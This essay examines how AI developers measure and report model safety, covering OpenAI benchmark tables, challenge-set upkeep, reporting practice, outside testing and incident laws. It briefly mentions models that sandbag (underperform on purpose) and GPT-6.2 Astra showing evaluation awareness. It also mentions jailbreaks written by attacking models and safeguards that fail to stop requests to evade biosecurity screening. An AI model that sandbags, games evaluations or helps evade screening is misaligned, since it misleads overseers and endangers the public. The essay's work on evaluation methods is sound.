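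Some of this progress is real, since developers collect failures in order to fix them. But it is hard to tell a general improvement from a narrow one. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI assembled a fixed set of jailbreaks that attacking models had written to defeat earlier GPT models. Half came from an attacker that OpenAI had not used to produce training data. A model that had only learned to resist the attacker used in training would do much worse on that half.

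### Production Benchmarks since GPT-5

OpenAI's Production Benchmarks had 11 categories when they were introduced in 2025 and have eight now, and the 2026 cards start their comparisons at GPT-5.1, so GPT-5's original scores do not fit into the same series. The table shows the percentage of replies without disallowed content. The first four columns of scores come from OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), published in April, and the last two from the July card for GPT-5.6.

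| Category | GPT-5.1 | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.5 (April) | GPT-5.5 (July) | GPT-5.6 Sol (July) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Violent wrongdoing | 95.5 | 97.5 | 97.1 | 97.9 | 94.0 | 93.4 |
| Non-violent wrongdoing | 99.0 | 99.3 | 100 | 99.3 | 98.7 | 98.7 |
| Extremism | 100 | 100 | 100 | 92.5 | 92.5 | 96.2 |
| Hate | 80.8 | 92.7 | 94.3 | 86.8 | 100 | 98.2 |
| Harassment | 70.6 | 81.0 | 79.0 | 82.2 | (merged with hate) | (merged with hate) |
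| Self-harm | 92.6 | 96.1 | 98.7 | 95.9 | 91.7 | 94.5 |
| Gore | 80.0 | 87.7 | 83.1 | 84.6 | 80.0 | 70.8 |
| Sexual content | 93.3 | 94.0 | 93.3 | 92.5 | 94.4 | 94.8 |
| Sexual content involving minors | 91.6 | 94.8 | 96.6 | 94.1 | 93.8 | 97.3 |

Scores rose in eight of the nine categories between GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, and extremism was already at 100%. There has been no general rise since then. GPT-5.6 Sol reached 98% in only two categories, and its gore score was the lowest in the series. The set as a whole was therefore not close to its ceiling in July, although the non-violent wrongdoing category was. GPT-5.4 had a perfect score in that category but still gave bad replies on the subject in production.

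Scores also fell between two of the faster Instant models, GPT-5.3 Instant and GPT-5.5 Instant, from 86.7% to 70.3% for gore and from 85.7% to 80.6% for sexual content. OpenAI found both falls statistically significant with McNemar's test, which uses only the conversations where one model passed and the other failed. OpenAI relies on a separate safeguard to keep graphic erotic content from users.

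Some of the score changes in the table come from how the models were measured. GPT-5.5's self-harm score fell by 4.2 points between April and July, and its gore score fell by 4.6. But OpenAI's July card lists the same scores as the April card for GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 in every category, including hate, even though OpenAI had merged harassment into that category between the two cards. OpenAI seems to have put old results for those three models next to new results for GPT-5.5. The July table shows the self-harm score falling by seven points from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5, but the April table shows a fall of less than three.

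Changing how models are measured can even reverse their ranking. In March, OpenAI reported that GPT-5.2 scored 99.1% on its test for sexual content involving minors, ahead of GPT-5.4 at 96.6%. In April, it reported 94.8% for GPT-5.2 and still 96.6% for GPT-5.4. OpenAI now warns readers not to compare scores across system cards.

The categories also appear to be small. OpenAI does not print their sizes beside the scores, but the extremism scores in the July card match 49, 51, 52 and 53 passes out of 53 conversations. If the test had 53 conversations, the drop from 100% to 92.5% was four conversations, and a paired test would give a 12.5% chance of a result this lopsided if the two models were equally good. The gore scores fit a test of 65 conversations, which would give GPT-5.6 Sol's 70.8% a 95% confidence interval of about 59% to 80%.

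In September OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra matched or outperformed GPT-5.6 Sol across all its safety evaluations. It also renamed the main measure "safe completion rate" and extended it to the model's actions. OpenAI published its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) on November 17. According to *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026), OpenAI found that the new GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of evaluation awareness than its predecessor. That makes high scores harder to interpret, even on an unsaturated test.

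### Upkeep and retirement

A team can keep a challenge set useful by dividing it into three parts.

- The *core* stays the same from one model to the next, so that the team can compare them.
- The *fresh part* contains recent failures. The team replaces it on a schedule, for example every three months, so that a busy or nervous team cannot put off the change.
- The *regression part* contains failures that recent models no longer show. The team expects a perfect score and investigates any miss.

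Nobody should train on the core or on the current fresh part. When fresh cases expire, the team can give some of them to the developers for training and move the others to the regression part. Unlike the core, the regression part can keep growing, because an automated grader can check a few thousand extra replies cheaply.

The team should also decide in advance when to retire a category from the main score. For example, it might move a category to the regression part once three successive models have each passed at least 98% of 200 held-back cases. The saturation index could serve the same purpose for a public benchmark with many competitors. Without a rule, a company could drop a test when the results become embarrassing or keep an easy one because the results look good.

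Few benchmark developers plan for their benchmarks to go out of date. One of the five developers Li and colleagues interviewed publishes each dataset with an estimated expiry date because he expects models to absorb the prompts. Another said that updating his mental health benchmark would require new data that he could not easily get. Benchmarks have no equivalent of the version numbers that software libraries use, or of the notices that warn users when a package is out of date. Li and colleagues want companies and universities to agree on when to retire a benchmark. The conditions they suggest are saturation, changes in what people mean by a concept such as hate speech, and a growing difference between the test items and what users write.

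Developers may also need to drop a faulty test. In April OpenAI decided to leave two tests out of future cards until it had repaired them. The tests measured whether a monitor could detect problems by reading a model's reasoning. Staff read the apparent mistakes and found that, in many of them, the monitor and the grader were checking for different things.

A team can fix a scoring rule and still compare new models with older ones if it rescores the older ones. OpenAI did this with HealthBench, its medical benchmark, which tends to reward long answers because they have more chances to meet a criterion. The company now subtracts 2.99 points for every 500 characters beyond 2,000. GPT-5.1 had the highest raw score of the five models in OpenAI's April comparison, at 64.2, but its answers averaged 4,222 characters. After the adjustment it had the lowest score, 50.9, while GPT-5.5 went from 58.4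 to 56.5.

### When an improved model looks worse

Refreshing a test has a drawback. Suppose a challenge set has 300 core cases and 200 fresh ones. The old model passes 240 of the core cases and 140 of the fresh ones, so the team publishes a score of 76%. It then replaces the fresh cases with 200 of the old model's recent failures and tests a new model.

| Cases | Old model | New model |
|---|---|---|
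| Core (300) | 240 (80%) | 270 (90%) |
| First fresh part (200) | 140 (70%) | not tested |
| Second fresh part (200) | 60 (30%) | 100 (50%) |
| Score published at release | 76% | 74% |

The published score falls by two points, although the new model did better on both sets of cases the two models have in common. The old model passes 60 of the cases it had previously failed because its replies vary between attempts.

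The old model scores 60% when rerun on the whole refreshed set, so the two-point fall becomes a 14-point rise. That rise overstates the new model's improvement, because the team chose the fresh cases from the old model's mistakes. The 10-point gain on the core is a fairer comparison, as long as the core wasn't drawn from either model's failures and nobody has tuned a model to it. A team that publishes only the combined score gives its developers a reason to avoid adding hard cases.

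### What to report

A reader cannot interpret a score without knowing how the team chose the cases, so a report should give results on both selected and ordinary conversations. OpenAI's March system card did this for GPT-5.4, which avoided disallowed harassment in 79.0% of conversations selected to be challenging and an estimated 99.9534% of ordinary ones.

The unit of measurement also affects how large an improvement appears. In conversations that users had flagged for factual errors, OpenAI found GPT-5.5's individual claims 23% more likely to be correct than GPT-5.4's. But its replies contained an error only 3% less often, because it made more claims per reply. A user who acts on the whole reply would notice the smaller improvement.

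A report should also give the number of cases, a confidence interval, the version of the test, and the score that would have stopped the release. After the GPT-4o rollback, OpenAI promised to let behaviour problems block launches. Its system cards refer to a "safety bar", but the Production Benchmark tables do not include the score needed to meet it.

Finally, developers should publish their forecasts and later report the results. The two are comparable only if developers keep the graders and the sampling fixed. In March, OpenAI put GPT-5.2's rate of disallowed sexual content in production at 59.5 per 100,000 replies, but Williams and colleagues later put it at 88.7. The samples or the grading must have differed, so readers cannot use the later study to check the March card's forecast for GPT-5.4.

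The 2026 system cards for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 each meet part of this standard. OpenAI discloses how it chose its challenging cases, names the tests it has retired, and gives 95% confidence intervals for the fixed set of jailbreaks. A dated change log records corrections, including to HealthBench scores that were wrong because of a misconfiguration.

OpenAI does less well on forecasts. It was unable to check its forecasts for GPT-5.5, and in July it promised to make such checks a priority. But its September card has no section on how accurate July's forecast for GPT-5.6 Sol was, and no section with a forecast of disallowed content in ChatGPT.

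Anthropic is clearer than OpenAI about uncertainty and test conditions. For Fable 5.1's longer conversations about suicide and self-harm, it gives a margin of error and reports scores with and without its website's system prompt. It also says when it grades strictly. On this evidence, Anthropic's card is the better guide to how far to trust a single score, though OpenAI's card better explains where the cases came from. The users in Anthropic's suicide and self-harm conversations are simulated, however, so Anthropic cannot convert the scores into a rate to compare later with production traffic.

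### What outsiders can check

Nobody outside OpenAI can rerun the Production Benchmarks, because they come from private conversations. Nobody can use them to compare companies, either. GPT-5.6 Sol's 94.5% on self-harm and Fable 5.1's 60% in longer conversations about self-harm come from different test sets and different graders, and each grader applied its own company's rules.

Outside organisations test models before release, but mainly for catastrophic risks. OpenAI's April card has sections on outside evaluations of biology, cyberattacks and sandbagging (deliberately underperforming on a test), but none on outside evaluations of mental health conversations or disallowed content.

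Such access can change a model before the public gets it. SecureBio, which works on biological risks, received GPT-6.2 Astra on October 26, 2026, and sent OpenAI its first findings four days later. According to SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), an early version with one layer of safeguards switched off rarely refused requests for help evading the screening meant to stop biological misuse, although versions with full safeguards refused throughout. OpenAI then supplied an updated version that refused every such request, and released the model on November 17. Clinicians could test a model's replies to people in crisis on a similar timetable, using conversations they had written themselves. They would need supervised access to private conversations only to check a company's own scores.

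Public benchmarks remain useful because anyone can run them on any model, with the same items and grader, and publish the result whether or not the company likes it. They can also expose gaps in what companies report. In *The current SOTA model was released without safety evals*, Mahajan and a co-author (2026) describe accidentally running a biology benchmark on GPT-5.2 Pro, which cost $6,000. The model did noticeably better than they expected, so they looked for its safety results and found none for the Pro version. They later found none for GPT-5.4 Pro either.

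They also added a correction acknowledging that the Pro versions are probably the ordinary models with extra software around them. OpenAI describes GPT-5.5 Pro similarly. It treats the ordinary model's safety results as a strong guide to the Pro version's, and tests Pro separately where it thinks the difference could matter. That may be reasonable, but readers need to know which version produced each score.

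Mahajan and a co-author propose that a team of one to three people run a standard collection of tests on every major model released without a substantial system card. They also want companies to share their safety test sets, if necessary only with approved researchers. Li and colleagues ask for less. They suggest that companies could at least describe their internal methods, and that a body such as NIST could tell benchmark developers who is using their work. Replaying public conversations from WildChat is another option that needs no company's permission.

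If companies shared their test sets, their scores would be comparable, but they could also train on each other's tests. An independent body could avoid this by collecting from several companies the conversations in which models failed, removing personal details, and testing every new model on them without releasing the conversations. Companies would have to trust this body with their users' data, and users would have to agree to share it.

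### What incident-reporting laws would reveal

Laws that require companies to report incidents could give outsiders another source of evidence, but most of these laws concern disasters. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of the most advanced models to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's emergency services office within 15 days. The term covers harm from a catastrophic risk, which the law defines as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage in a single incident. It also covers deaths or injuries resulting from stolen model weights or loss of control over a model, and some cases in which a model deceives its developer. A chatbot encouraging one person's suicidal plan would not normally qualify. The state will publish only anonymised summaries.

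New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027, and shortens the deadline to 72 hours for large developers. It too focuses on catastrophic risk, so it will reveal little about ordinary harm to users.

The European Union's AI Act has a broader definition. Companies with the most capable general-purpose models must report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office, including any that lead directly or indirectly to one person's death or to serious harm to someone's health. A suicide after months of conversations with a chatbot could therefore count. The company would first have to learn of the death and accept that its model might have contributed, and the law does not require it to publish the report. A misleading answer that causes someone a week of needless worry falls well below the threshold.

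California's companion-chatbot law, SB 243, comes closest to the subject of the tests described here. It applies to chatbots that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over time. From July 2027, operators must report each year how often they referred users to crisis services, along with their procedures for responding to suicidal thoughts. The referral count will be hard to interpret. If 1,000 users of each of two chatbots mention suicide, and the first chatbot recognises 900 and the second 500, the second will report fewer referrals despite performing worse. The count also won't show what else the chatbot wrote to those users or what happened to them.

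None of these laws requires a company to publish how often its model gives unsafe replies. Lawsuits may reveal more about individual cases, because courts can order a company to hand over records that no reporting law covers, although judges may keep private conversations sealed. By February 2026, a California court had combined several mental health cases about ChatGPT into one proceeding, and the plaintiffs' lawyers planned to file more, according to OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026).
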